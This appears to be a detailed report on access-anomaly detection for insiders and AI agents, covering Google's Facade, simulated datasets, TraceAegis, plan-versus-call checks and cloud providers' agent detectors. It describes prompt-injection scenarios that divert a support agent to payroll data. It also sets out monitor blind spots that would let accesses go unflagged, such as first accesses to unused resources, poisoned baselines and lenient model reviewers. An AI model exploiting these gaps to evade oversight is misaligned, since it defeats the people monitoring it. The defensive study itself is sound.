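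Facade describes a resource by the people who have used it. If Ana has opened a design document six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, the description is Ana 60%, Ben 30% and Chloe 10%, and it changes with every new access. The system ignores the document's text and the type of access, so reading a file and sharing it look the same. Ignoring these details makes the method easy to extend to new kinds of log, but the difference between reading a table and writing to it may matter a great deal for an agent.

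It describes a person by job family, length of employment and four weighted lists of colleagues:

- people in the same meetings, with more weight for frequent and small meetings
- people who review the person's code or whose code the person reviews
- people with the same manager, and at half the weight those who share only a manager's manager
- people in the same cost centre.

Google refreshes these lists daily. The description doesn't include the person's own name, so Facade can score a new employee as soon as the company's records show a manager and a cost centre. It also doesn't need retraining when someone changes teams.

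One neural network converts the person's description into a vector, and a separate network for each of the three kinds of access does the same for the resource's description. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two vectors. Because both have length 1 and no negative entries, the score runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

Suppose an engineer's vector is (0.96, 0.28) and a neighbouring team's design document has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6, or about 0.94, and the distance between them is 0.06. A payroll table at (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.28 with the engineer's vector, so its distance is 0.72. The actual vectors have more dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Training adjusts the networks to place real pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart, using ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

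### From unusual accesses to unusual people

Ten billion events a year is about 27 million a day, so even rare scoring errors produce many false alerts. Facade first discards high-scoring events that similar employees share, since a common business reason, such as a new project, probably explains them. In Google's configuration, one matching colleague is enough to remove an event.

The benefit of this filter depended on the kind of resource. For requests to internal sites and services, it lowered the false positive rate needed to find the top attack events by a factor of more than 20. For tables the factor was almost 2, and for documents the filter made no noticeable difference.

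Facade then groups events by person, so that several moderately suspicious accesses count together. It clusters each person's similar accesses from the past seven days, then adds up the highest score from each cluster. Suppose one employee sends 300 requests to the same internal site, each with a score of 0.3. These form one cluster, so the total is 0.3. Another employee opens a hardware schematic (0.9), a table of creators' earnings (0.8) and a list of unfixed security flaws (0.7). If these fall into separate clusters, the total is 2.4.

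| Employee | Sum of all scores | Sum of each cluster's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 similar requests | 90 | 0.3 |
| Three unrelated accesses | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The plain sum ranks the wrong employee first, while the clustered sum gives repetition almost no weight. Extra accesses can occasionally rearrange the clusters and lower a person's total, so an attacker might in theory hide by adding more activity.

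### Fifteen volunteers

To test the system, Google asked fifteen employees to play malicious insiders for two weeks under supervision. Most were software engineers, and all were familiar with the company's internal tools. Each had to look for sensitive information about one of four targets, outside their normal work. The organisers didn't give them attack plans or name specific files. The volunteers used the permissions they already had, could work together, and took no data out of the company. Investigators later used the volunteers' reports to identify 980 attack-related events.

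| Target | All events | Requests to sites and services | Documents | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 325 | 260 | 60 | 5 |
| Hardware product | 307 | 176 | 123 | 8 |
| Security research | 180 | 123 | 54 | 3 |
| Media-sharing platform | 168 | 127 | 21 | 20 |

The main model's training data ended 90 days before the exercise. Kantchelian and colleagues ranked the attack events among employees' other activity and measured what proportion of the list an analyst would have to read to find them. The middle column below converts those proportions into daily workloads, at 27 million events a day.

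| Share of events an analyst reads | Events a day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | about 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 0.001% | about 270 | Four, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 0.01% | about 2,700 | Nearly 10% of those aimed at the hardware product, and some for two other targets |

A false positive rate below 0.0003% is impressive because the ranking picks out one access among hundreds of thousands without any example of an attack. But someone still has to read about 80 unrelated events a day, and Kantchelian and colleagues found continuous auditing of single events too expensive to use alone.

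Auditing people worked better. Each day the analysts would investigate the ten highest-ranked employees whom they had not investigated in the past week. Over two weeks, these 140 audits found 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers. Auditing 140 of the 100,000 employees at random would find 0.02 attackers on average. Simpler ways of combining a person's scores, such as the sum or the maximum, needed orders of magnitude more audits to do as well.

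With only 15 attackers in the test, the long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. The calculation also assumes that an analyst who investigates an attacker always recognises the attack. However, Google has other defences, and in its first weeks of real use Facade uncovered several serious incidents that nobody had suspected. These results suggest that a detector like Facade might be worthwhile as an inexpensive extra chance of catching insiders, but should not be expected to stop most of them.

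Facade performed almost as well with older training data. The team tested four models whose training data ended between 0 and 365 days before the exercise. The newer models did slightly better only when analysts reviewed between 0.01% and 0.1% of events, far more than they could read in practice.

Bad training data had a larger effect. In one experiment the team copied the attack events into the training data and labelled them normal. With up to four copies, the model still ranked attack events in the top 0.001%. With sixteen, analysts had to read the top 0.01% to find them, and with 256 the model did worse than random. An intruder would therefore have to repeat an attack many times before Facade treated it as normal.

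In another experiment, the team replaced some real events with random mismatches, as if the log had named the wrong person. Detection in the top 0.001% held up only while fewer than 1% of events were wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues consider a higher error rate unacceptable in a normal company. Error rates in agents' logs may well exceed 1%, since many agents run on shared accounts. These accounts cause more regular errors than random mismatches, so the 1% limit may not apply exactly.

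### Accesses that Facade misses

The volunteers in the exercise had to look outside their own area, which made them easier for Facade to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect an engineer who steals the designs for their own project, because that engineer opens the same files as usual.

Facade also can't score the very first access to a resource. It describes a resource by its past users, so a resource with no recorded users has no description, and the system drops the access. But if Omar opens a payroll table for the first time, and the payslip team already uses that table every day, Facade does score his access, probably highly.

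This shortcut is reasonable for employees, since the first person to open a document is usually its author. It is riskier for agents with broad permissions. Suppose the furniture shop's finance database includes an archive of closed accounts that nobody has opened since logging began. The support agent doesn't need the archive but can read it. If a planted instruction makes the agent open it, a system like Facade drops that first access. By the next read, the support agent is the archive's only known user, so the read may look normal.

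The tables that an overly broad permission exposes are often unused, so the detector is weakest where the surplus permission is most dangerous. An operator could add a separate rule that raises an alert when any agent opens an old resource with no recorded users. Alternatively, the operator could describe such a resource by its owner, or by the users of the folder or database that contains it.

Facade also worked better for documents and tables than for requests to websites and services. A document has one permanent identifier, but a single host name can cover hundreds of different functions, so a list of its users reveals little. Google got better identifiers for some well-known sites by extracting details such as ticket numbers from the address. Commands typed by hand have no obvious identifier. Much of what agents do consists of such requests and commands, so an operator who wants to monitor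 them this way should probably log the specific record or method behind each tool call.

### What could replace colleagues for an agent

Facade's lists of colleagues don't apply to service accounts or AI agents, but Kantchelian et al. think the training method could be adapted. The way Facade represents resources needs less change, because a table's list of past users can include agents as well as people.

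An agent's owner is the most direct substitute. If the shop's finance team runs an agent, a monitor could describe the agent by the team's members, so that tables finance staff use would look ordinary for it. This doesn't help if one IT department sets up every agent, because every agent would then have the same description. For an agent that acts on Dana's behalf, the monitor could use Dana's colleagues instead. That requires a log that includes Dana's name and access to the shop's staff records, which the platform's operator may not have.

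The agent's declared purpose is another candidate. A language model could turn a sentence such as "answers questions about orders and refunds" into a vector, and training could then move that vector close to those of the relevant tables. But developers often write these descriptions vaguely and forget to update them. An administrator who wants fewer alerts could also declare a broader purpose.

The list of tools is more reliable, because the platform needs it to run the agent, but it could still mislead the training. If one tool opens only the invoices table, the classifier can spot many mismatched pairs by checking whether the agent has the right tool for the table, much as it could by comparing usernames. It would then learn which accesses are possible but little about which are suspicious. A general database tool, however, doesn't indicate which tables the agent needs.

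Sibling agents, which run from the same template, are the closest equivalent to colleagues. They may be too similar for Facade's filter, though, because one planted instruction could reach several of them. An operator would have to require more than one match or exclude siblings from the filter.

No one yet knows which of these features would work, alone or together. Google's model also learned from at least 100,000 people and 10 billion events, while a small retailer on a shared platform might have three agents and a dozen clerks.

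### Tests on simulated employees

Few companies could repeat Google's exercise, and Google has published Facade's code but not its logs. Many researchers use simulated logs instead, most often the CERT Insider Threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes software that generated such data for a US defence research programme. The software produced 500 days of workstation logs for a large imaginary organisation. It gave each employee friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, which affected their behaviour. In one scripted attack, an employee angered by teammates' layoffs starts keeping irregular hours and uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

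Synthetic data exposes no real person's activity, so anyone can use it and repeat an experiment. Every attack in it is correctly labeled, which is almost never true of real logs. Glasser and Lindauer found it useful for checking that a detector's software works as designed.

They also said that simulated data can test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious, because the simulation's designers decide that themselves. Good results on such data show that a detector can find attacks as the designers imagined them, amid normal work as they imagined it.

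CERT's simulated harmless behaviour is the greater problem for access monitoring. Kantchelian and colleagues object that CERT generates it by random sampling, which makes it far more predictable than the behaviour they see at Google. A detector would therefore raise fewer false alerts on CERT than in a real company. Even so, published false positive rates on CERT are often around 1%, thousands of times the false positive rate at which Facade found its first attack event.

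Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tested how well results on CERT carry over to other data. They had language models play the staff of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with 20 simulated employees each, and called the resulting logs ChimeraLog. They trained four existing types of detector on one dataset and tested them on either the same dataset or a different one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The ranges cover the three organisations.

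| Detector | Trained and tested on CERT | Trained and tested on ChimeraLog | Trained on CERT, tested on ChimeraLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network | 0.92 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.46 |
| Graph network | 0.94 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.46 |
| DS-IID, a deep-learning model | 0.96 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.46–0.47 |

In the last column, the first three detectors flagged every case as an attack. Their precision was 30%, so about 30% of the test cases must have been attacks. The proportion in any real company is far lower, which makes the other scores weaker evidence too. DS-IID's accuracy, precision and recall on CERT imply that attacks made up about a third of its test cases and that its false positive rate was about 2%. Each case was one employee's activity on one day. In a company of 100,000 people, DS-IID, which had the best F1 score, would therefore wrongly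 flag nearly 2,000 employees a day, compared with Google's budget of ten audits.

Yu and colleagues also asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 log entries from each dataset. CERT scored 1.78 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for ChimeraLog and 4.25 for TWOS, which recorded real people in a competition. The experts complained mainly that CERT's text is meaningless, but this matters little for a monitor that uses only records of who opened what. Yu and colleagues found CERT's daily rhythm of activity fairly normal. The low rating is therefore weaker evidence than Google's objection against using CERT to test access monitoring.

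Recent results on CERT look much better than Facade's, but they come from easier tasks. *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (Cain and Beadles, 2026) trained a model to reconstruct which kinds of activity an employee performed in each hour of a day, and flagged days that the model reconstructed badly as suspicious. Its precision, averaged across levels of recall, was 0.71, compared with 0.23 for a standard model that used only the amount of activity. At some thresholds it raised no false alarms.

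However, they included only employees who became attackers at some point in the simulation, to measure changes in a person's behaviour without confusing them with differences between people. This choice also excluded employees who never attack, who would cause most of the false alarms in a real company. The model counts types of activity, so it could flag a strange day but not identify the file that made it strange.

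Cain and Beadles found that adding up the scores for an employee's two most suspicious days worked better than adding up three, because CERT's attacks are concentrated in a day or two. Facade's clustering also favours a few extreme accesses. But this agreement only weakly supports either method, since CERT's attacks may be short only because of how its designers wrote the scripts.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that false positives on CERT fell from about 80 a day to about 6 once its detector required supporting evidence before raising an alert. The paper presents this as a test on data from a real enterprise, which CERT is not. The improvement may be real, but it is weak evidence of how many false alerts the detector would raise at an actual company.

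*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is a newer simulated benchmark that includes logs from login services and attacks that rely on tricking a colleague, both of which CERT lacks. Flynt used it to test ten language models as detectors. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed by a factor of about 100 in how often they flagged harmless activity, so ranking them by F1 alone would hide the difference that matters most to an analyst. Detection is still easier on this benchmark than in practice, because attacks are relatively common (3.6% of records) and some records contain hints, such as a field that marks an internet address as anomalous.

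In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues took a middle course between simulation and an exercise like Google's by inserting fictional attacks into records of real people's activity. This keeps the irregularity of normal work, which is the hardest part to invent, but researchers still have to invent the attacks. An operator of agents could likewise add scripted misuse to a copy of its own access logs, without exposing real data to an attack.

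ChimeraLog also contains some evidence about agents, although Yu and colleagues built it to study people. With the same prompts for the simulated technology company, OpenAI's model produced an average of 6,627 events and Google's Gemini produced 4,522. The number of messages between simulated employees differed even more, at 2,829 for OpenAI's model and 349 for Gemini. Agents running on DeepSeek's model often worked until nearly midnight because they got stuck revising documents. Differences this large are a reason to start a new baseline when an agent's model changes.

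## Experiments on the access traces of agents and services

Researchers have also tested access monitoring on AI agents, ordinary services, and the accounts that programs use in the cloud. Most of these tests rely on artificial activity, as CERT does, so the same caution applies to their false alarm figures.

### Learning an agent's routine from its tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns the order in which an agent calls its tools and the circumstances of each call. The detector reads logs from a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records each call's tool name, input, output and position in the sequence. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which the operator of a shared platform may not be allowed to see.

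The main example is an agent that directs patients to the right office of a clinic. It calls one tool to list the symptom keywords that the clinic recognises and another to get recommended offices for the patient's symptoms. It then opens the checklist of each recommended office. Each of the 18 offices has its own checklist tool, so a tool's name identifies a resource about as precisely as a table's name would.

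A monitor that memorised whole sequences would be too strict. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may open the two checklists in either order:

- keywords → offices → orthopaedics → psychiatry
- keywords → offices → psychiatry → orthopaedics

TraceAegis therefore gives each tool a level. The level starts as the tool's earliest position in any normal run, and an algorithm adjusts the levels until no normal run returns to an earlier level. In this example, the keyword tool gets level 1 and the recommendation tool level 2. The orthopaedics and psychiatry tools each come third in one of the runs, so both get level 3, and the detector ignores their order. It then cuts each run into short units with one tool from each level, such as "keywords → offices → psychiatry".

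This step needs varied examples. If the log contained only the first of the two runs, psychiatry would get level 4, as though it always had to follow orthopaedics, and the next patient who needed only psychiatry would cause a false alarm.

A language model next writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", from the inputs and outputs of the unit's calls. The model then merges the rules for units that contain the same tools, which could give "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". It keeps conditions that recur and drops outliers, so a rare but genuine symptom may disappear from the rule.

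### Checking a new run

Suppose a patient reports foot pain, and a corrupted response from the recommendation tool sends the agent to the ear, nose and throat office. The gateway records three calls:

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| List keywords | None | Accepted keywords, including "foot pain" |
| Recommend offices | "foot pain" | "Ear, nose and throat" |
| Ear, nose and throat checklist | None | The checklist |

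TraceAegis first checks the run's structure. The three calls form a single unit that appears in many earlier runs for patients with sore throats, so the run passes this check. A language model then compares the run's conditions with the rule for that unit, which might list sore throat, earache and hearing loss. TraceAegis flags the run because foot pain resembles none of these.

The comparison is deliberately loose. "Chest discomfort" counts as "chest pain", and one matching symptom is enough. This prevents some false alarms, but it also means that a patient with both foot pain and a sore throat could get only the throat checklist without an alert.

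Other runs would fail the structural check. If the agent opened a checklist before asking for the keywords, or searched the disk for sensitive files after getting a recommendation, the run would contain a unit that no normal run had produced.

The design of the furniture shop support agent's tools determines whether the structural check can catch it reading payroll data. If payroll had its own lookup tool, the agent's first use of it would fail the check. If the agent reached every table through one general database tool, a payroll read would look like any other query in the sequence, and only the comparison of inputs could catch it.

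### What TraceAegis caught

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and a procurement agent for a fictional car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, using invented tasks and altered tool responses. Half the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as choosing psychiatry for back pain.

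The experiments compared TraceAegis with the same language models working without its levels and rules. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which also imply that half the test runs were abnormal.

| Agent and model | Abnormal runs caught: model alone | With TraceAegis | Harmless runs flagged: model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
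| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Procurement, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

The biggest improvement was on familiar sequences with the wrong content. For the procurement agent, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of these 150 runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis. But in three of the four comparisons, TraceAegis also raised more false alarms. At these rates, if an agent handled 1,000 requests a day and one was harmful, TraceAegis would flag 33 to 76 harmless runs to catch it, a precision of 1% to 3%.

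Without the levels, the clinic system flagged 49% of harmless runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 74% with GPT-OSS-120B, because the model merged visits to several offices into one muddled rule. Removing the rules had a smaller effect, lowering recall from 96–97% to about 92% and raising the false positive rate to 10–14%.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that a technology company uses to find code vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read, which made it write its report before finishing its checks, or run a script where it would normally follow a link. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such runs (94%). This test is the closest to real use, although the attacks took place in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's ordinary runs TraceAegis flagged, so the test measures its recall but not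 its precision.

### Explicit signals and model judgement

TraceAegis combines two approaches that other detectors usually keep apart. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and classed nine of them as detecting abnormal runs. Three score explicit signals, such as the order of calls, their timing or the flow of data between them. Two of those detectors learn what is normal from earlier runs, while the third looks for an agent stuck repeating similar calls and needs no history. The other six ask a language model whether the run makes sense given its task, the agent's expected behaviour or a set of safety requirements.

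A detector based on signals can often work from tool names, times and counts. A model that judges a run against its task needs the task description and usually the contents of the calls. On a multi-tenant platform, such a model reads customers' messages and records, which some tenants may not allow.

Using a language model to judge events is also far slower and more expensive than using conventional detectors. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured both approaches in a simulated company. The conventional detectors took about 11 microseconds per event, and processing a day's roughly 420,000 events cost about $0.0001. Language models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost $0.0008 to $0.009 per alert. Sending every event to the cheaper model would cost about $340 a day, so Canale used the conventional detectors to select about 85 alerts a day for the model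 to review.

The two approaches also fail differently. Detectors based on signals tend to flag harmless new activity and miss harmful activity that looks routine. Language models can dismiss a real attack because it has a plausible innocent explanation. In one of Canale's tests, model review cut false alerts from about 33 a day to about 3. But of 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed every alert for 12, and a cheaper Gemini model did so for 17. Every event the models cited was real, so they hadn't invented evidence.

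Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. High-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. The full system, which also had better alerts, found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alerts a day, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed four.

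Many monitors shorten or filter a long run before the model evaluates it, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can remove a decisive step. Most of the nine detectors would also be hard to use for blocking. Only four can work while the agent is still running, and six give one verdict on the whole run, which leaves an analyst to find the access that caused it. Attackers who understand either kind of detector can evade it.

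### Comparing the plan with the calls

A monitor can also compare what an agent did with what it said it would do. Toruk (2026), in *BekchiAI*, describes a platform that records an agent's plan, including the tools and web addresses it intends to use, and then sorts its calls into three groups. Suppose the support agent plans to look up Dana's order, look up the invoice and save a draft apology, but a planted instruction diverts it:

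| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Planned and used | Order lookup, invoice lookup |
| Used but unplanned | Payroll lookup |
| Planned but unused | Save draft |

The platform also checks whether an unplanned site's name is within two character changes of a trusted one, as "examp1e.com" is of "example.com".

This method needs no history, so it could work on an agent's first day or on a task that nobody has requested before. However, Toruk reports no detection or false alarm figures for it. It would probably raise false alarms when an agent has good reason to change its plan. For example, if the invoice shows that a refund has already gone out, the agent should probably check the refunds table, even though it didn't plan to. The method would probably also miss some improper access. It compares tool names, so a planned call to a general database tool would match whichever table the agent opened.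 And if the agent writes its plan after reading a malicious email, the payroll lookup may already be in the plan. The plan is a better reference if the agent writes it from the user's request before opening anything else.

### Services in a simulated company

Ordinary services are a useful comparison because they run fixed code. The simulated company, which Canale modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, has 200 employees and 23 services running on 166 machines, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, including a service that copies a whole table of user data and one that calls a method it has never called before. Each detector learned from the first 12 hours of a 36-hour simulation, and Canale averaged the results over ten simulations.

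One detector keeps a baseline for each person, service, device and job. It flags combinations it hasn't seen before and volumes far from the average. It caught every new service call, but across all types of activity it raised 317 false alerts a day. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, it found only 7% of the attacks. The baseline covered only 12 hours, and a longer one would probably have helped.

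Detection also depends on how a company logs its calls. In a separate test with 23 new service calls, a system that combined several signals found 18 of them. It found all 23 when it also had five-minute totals for every pair of services, which took 19,000 rows a day. When it instead had detailed records of one call in 1,024, which added 334,000 records a day, it found only 19. An operator that can't keep full traces of its agents' calls may therefore do better with complete counts than with a detailed sample.

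To reduce false alerts, Canale gave less weight to rules that fire often. A signal with score s, from a rule that fires f times a day, gets the weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Each signal then changes the account's risk from r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

and the risk halves every six hours. Suppose a service calls a new method and soon afterwards sends data to a new address, and each signal has a weight of 0.5. The risk rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which passes the alert threshold of 0.7. Neither signal would have caused an alert alone.

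This weighting found 49% of the attacks within the limit of ten false alerts a day. The share rose to 71% when Canale also passed some of the risk to connected accounts and added exceptions for rules that often fired on harmless activity. But Canale had tuned the rules using only 16 of the attack types. The tuned system found 97% of the attacks of those types and 30% of those of the ten types that Canale wrote later.

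The baseline detector found 57% of the attacks that misused people's accounts but only 38% of those involving services and machines. Much of this gap comes from what the detector measured, rather than from services being harder to baseline. Three of the eight attack types in the second group were bulk copies, and the detector didn't measure how much data each service read or sent in those systems. When a service that reads a customer table every day copies the whole table, there is no first-time access to detect.

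Canale then added a baseline for volume that adjusted for the hour of day. With it, the full system detected 29 of 39 bulk copies, up from none, and raised no extra false alerts. A version that ignored the hour detected 24 and flagged nightly backups as attacks. Canale designed both versions after noticing the gap, so they may do less well against other kinds of theft. The result suggests that a monitor for agents should track how much an agent reads as well as which tables it opens.

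The simulated company is more orderly than a real one, since every system keeps logs and employees are about equally active. The detectors did much worse on real records. Canale tried them on 11 days of logs from a server in a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The principals in these logs were programs. Flagging new combinations caught all three labelled attacks but raised 51,000 false alerts a day. The best method caught all three with 109 false alerts a day, and no method caught any attack within the limit of ten false alerts a day.

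### Cloud accounts

Canale's results come mostly from simulation, but the security company CrowdStrike has tested a detector on logs from real organisations. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 days of AWS activity logs from five organisations, covering both people and programs. The detector represents accounts and resources as points in a network and each access as a link between two of them. It learns to tell real links from invented ones, much as Facade separates real pairs from mismatched ones. It also updates a memory of each account and resource after every access, so new behaviour can soon start to look normal without retraining.

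The team trained the detector on the first 95% of each log and tested it on the remaining three days or so. A cloud security expert then rated every alert.

| | Graph detector | Rule-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts across the five organisations | 1,066 | 3,358 |
| Rated harmless | 942 (88%) | 3,282 (98%) |
| Rated medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |

The graph detector raised roughly one alert an hour or fewer for four organisations and about 11 an hour for the largest. A single analyst could probably handle one alert an hour. But the expert reviewed only events that one of the detectors had flagged, so the number of missed attacks is unknown.

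The graph detector missed at least one event that the rules caught, in which someone manually deleted a storage bucket. The account that deleted it had often used that bucket, so the detector treated the deletion as routine use. The detector also records only the bucket's name, not the files inside, so it can't detect an account's first access to a particular file.

Results on synthetic cloud logs look much better. Madireddy (2025), in *Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access Management*, reports precision of 93%, recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 4%. These figures imply that about 37% of the test events were attacks. The abstract mentions real data, but the experimental setup describes only generated logs for 500 users and 300 resources. One of CrowdStrike's smaller organisations had about 21,500 distinct events in three days. A false positive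 rate of 4% there would mean about 860 false alerts, compared with the 87 that CrowdStrike's detector raised.

### Whether agents are regular enough for a baseline

Agents may well be easier to baseline than people, because an agent often has one job, doesn't change departments and doesn't open files out of curiosity. On the other hand, language models may vary too much for past behaviour to be a useful guide. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some support to this view in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, which describes applications built on language models as non-deterministic, with failures that depend on context and are hard to characterise with standard measures. However, it is a position paper without experiments, and they see these properties as a reason for more monitoring.

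CrowdStrike's results partly fit the first argument. Most of the serious alerts concerned accounts that seemed to belong to people, and organisations with more automation had fewer such alerts. This could be because programs behave regularly, or because the detector misses programs that attackers have taken over. Regularity differed widely between organisations. Merging identical events within each half hour shrank one organisation's log about 40-fold and another's only by half.

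None of these experiments compared people and agents doing the same work, so they can't settle the question in general, but they suggest that the answer depends on the kind of agent.

The argument for regularity is strongest for agents with a fixed workflow, such as the clinic agent or one that matches invoices to deliveries. TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences from the procurement agent, but it also flagged 3% to 8% of harmless runs in the two simulated workflows. A fixed workflow therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms.

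A support agent like the furniture shop's opens the same few tables every day but a different customer's record for almost every ticket. A baseline of the tables it opens could therefore work well, while a baseline of individual records would flag nearly every ticket. To protect the records, a monitor could check whether each invoice belongs to the order in the ticket, much as TraceAegis checks symptoms against offices. An operator can find the right level of detail by measuring how often the agent's normal work leads to first-time access at each level.

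The sceptics are probably right about open-ended agents, such as general assistants and research agents. In one hour, a company-wide assistant might open payroll for the finance director and source code for an engineer, so its own history would be little help in judging whether the next access is appropriate. The history of the person it is working for could be more useful, provided the log identifies both the agent and the person. Otherwise the monitor has to compare each access with the current task, using a plan or a model's judgement, and the operator has to accept the cost and errors of those methods. An operator can still set a fixed alert for the few resources that hardly any request should involve, such as logging settings. Changes to those settings made up most of the alerts that CrowdStrike's expert rated as medium risk.

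## What cloud providers' detectors for agents do

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer detectors for unusual behaviour by AI agents. Only Microsoft documents an alert for an agent that accesses a resource it doesn't usually use. Amazon's new baselines cover how an agent calls its model, and Google's detector checks the agent's sessions for signs of misuse. Most public evidence on these services is the companies' own documentation, which describes what the products are meant to do but gives little indication of how well they work.

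### Microsoft Entra ID Protection

Many companies use Microsoft Entra ID to manage logins. When an agent requests access to another service, Entra checks the agent's identity and issues a token. According to Microsoft, ID Protection for agents builds a baseline of an agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when its behaviour looks suspicious. Six kinds of event can contribute to that risk. The last column of the table below gives an example of what the detection for each kind would probably miss.

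| Detection | Trigger | Probable blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Theft from a resource the agent uses every day |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | A large copy made during one sign-in |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to use a resource without authorisation and fails | Misuse of a permission the agent does have |
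| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already under suspicion | Misuse by a user whom nobody suspects yet |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | A new kind of attack |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that an attacker controls the agent | An attack that no one has noticed |

Broad permissions weaken the third detection. The furniture shop's support agent can read the whole finance database, so its attempt to open payroll would succeed, leaving no failure to detect. If the administrator had limited the agent to invoices, the same attempt would have failed and might have raised an alert.

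The first detection depends on what counts as a resource, which Microsoft doesn't define in detail. Entra issues tokens for services, and its sign-in log records the service an agent requests, so the detection probably works at the level of services. It could flag the support agent's first sign-in to a separate payroll system, but would probably miss the agent's first read of a payroll table in a database it already uses for invoices.

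Microsoft also doesn't give the length of the baseline for agents. For human users, its detector for unlikely travel learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, and its detector for unfamiliar sign-ins learns for at least five days. A 10-login limit would suit an agent poorly, because an agent might sign in 10 times within its first minute and finish the learning period before doing any typical work.

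### Risk levels and blocking

Each detection contributes to the agent's risk level. An administrator can then use Conditional Access, Entra's system of access rules, to block agents whose risk is high. Microsoft offers a template for this policy but doesn't document how much one unfamiliar access raises the risk, so an operator can't tell whether a single first-time access is enough to block an agent.

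The administrator can respond to a flagged agent in four ways:

- **Confirm compromise** sets the risk to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents.
- **Confirm safe** removes the risk and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity.
- **Dismiss risk** closes the alert, but the system continues to flag similar activity.
- **Disable** prevents the agent from signing in at all.

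Confirming that an access is safe affects the baseline differently from dismissing the risk. If the support agent has a new monthly task in the tax system, the administrator should confirm that the access is safe. If the alert came from a planned security test, dismissing the risk is better, because a real intruder might later do the same thing. An administrator who mistakenly confirms an attack as safe could make the next one harder to detect.

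In workshop guidance on these policies, Microsoft rates their effect on users as low because "legitimate agents are unaffected". But the policies can affect legitimate agents, because the detector sometimes flags them by mistake. The option to confirm that a flagged agent is safe exists for these cases.

### "Offline" detection

Microsoft labels all six agent detections "offline", meaning that the system calculates the risk after the event instead of during the sign-in. Several long-established detections for human users, including leaked passwords and impossible travel, have the same label. An offline detection can lead to a block, but only for later requests.

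The word "offline" may have caused some confusion. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), published on 6 July, said it wasn't clear whether the agent detections were fully enabled, and quoted Microsoft's line about offline detections, apparently as a reason for doubt. The "offline" label doesn't mean that a detection isn't enabled, but the doubt was reasonable at the time because Microsoft's notice of 17 June, *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), scheduled general availability to begin in early July and finish by early August.

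The service should be available by late 2026 to customers with the required licence, which is Microsoft Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 according to the notice. Microsoft did not announce a change from offline to real-time detection in that notice.

### Amazon GuardDuty AI Protection

GuardDuty is AWS's service for detecting threats in customers' accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes a plan for AI systems that AWS added to the service in July 2026. The plan uses CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services, and builds a baseline for each account and each IAM identity (AWS's term for a principal).

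GuardDuty collects the relevant log entries through its own channel. The customer doesn't need to turn on data-event logging, and the account owner can't change what the channel records.

The plan can produce three kinds of alert, which AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* sets out in detail:

| Alert | What GuardDuty compares or checks |
|---|---|
| Anomalous model invocation | The model, the type of call, the network address and the client software, against past use |
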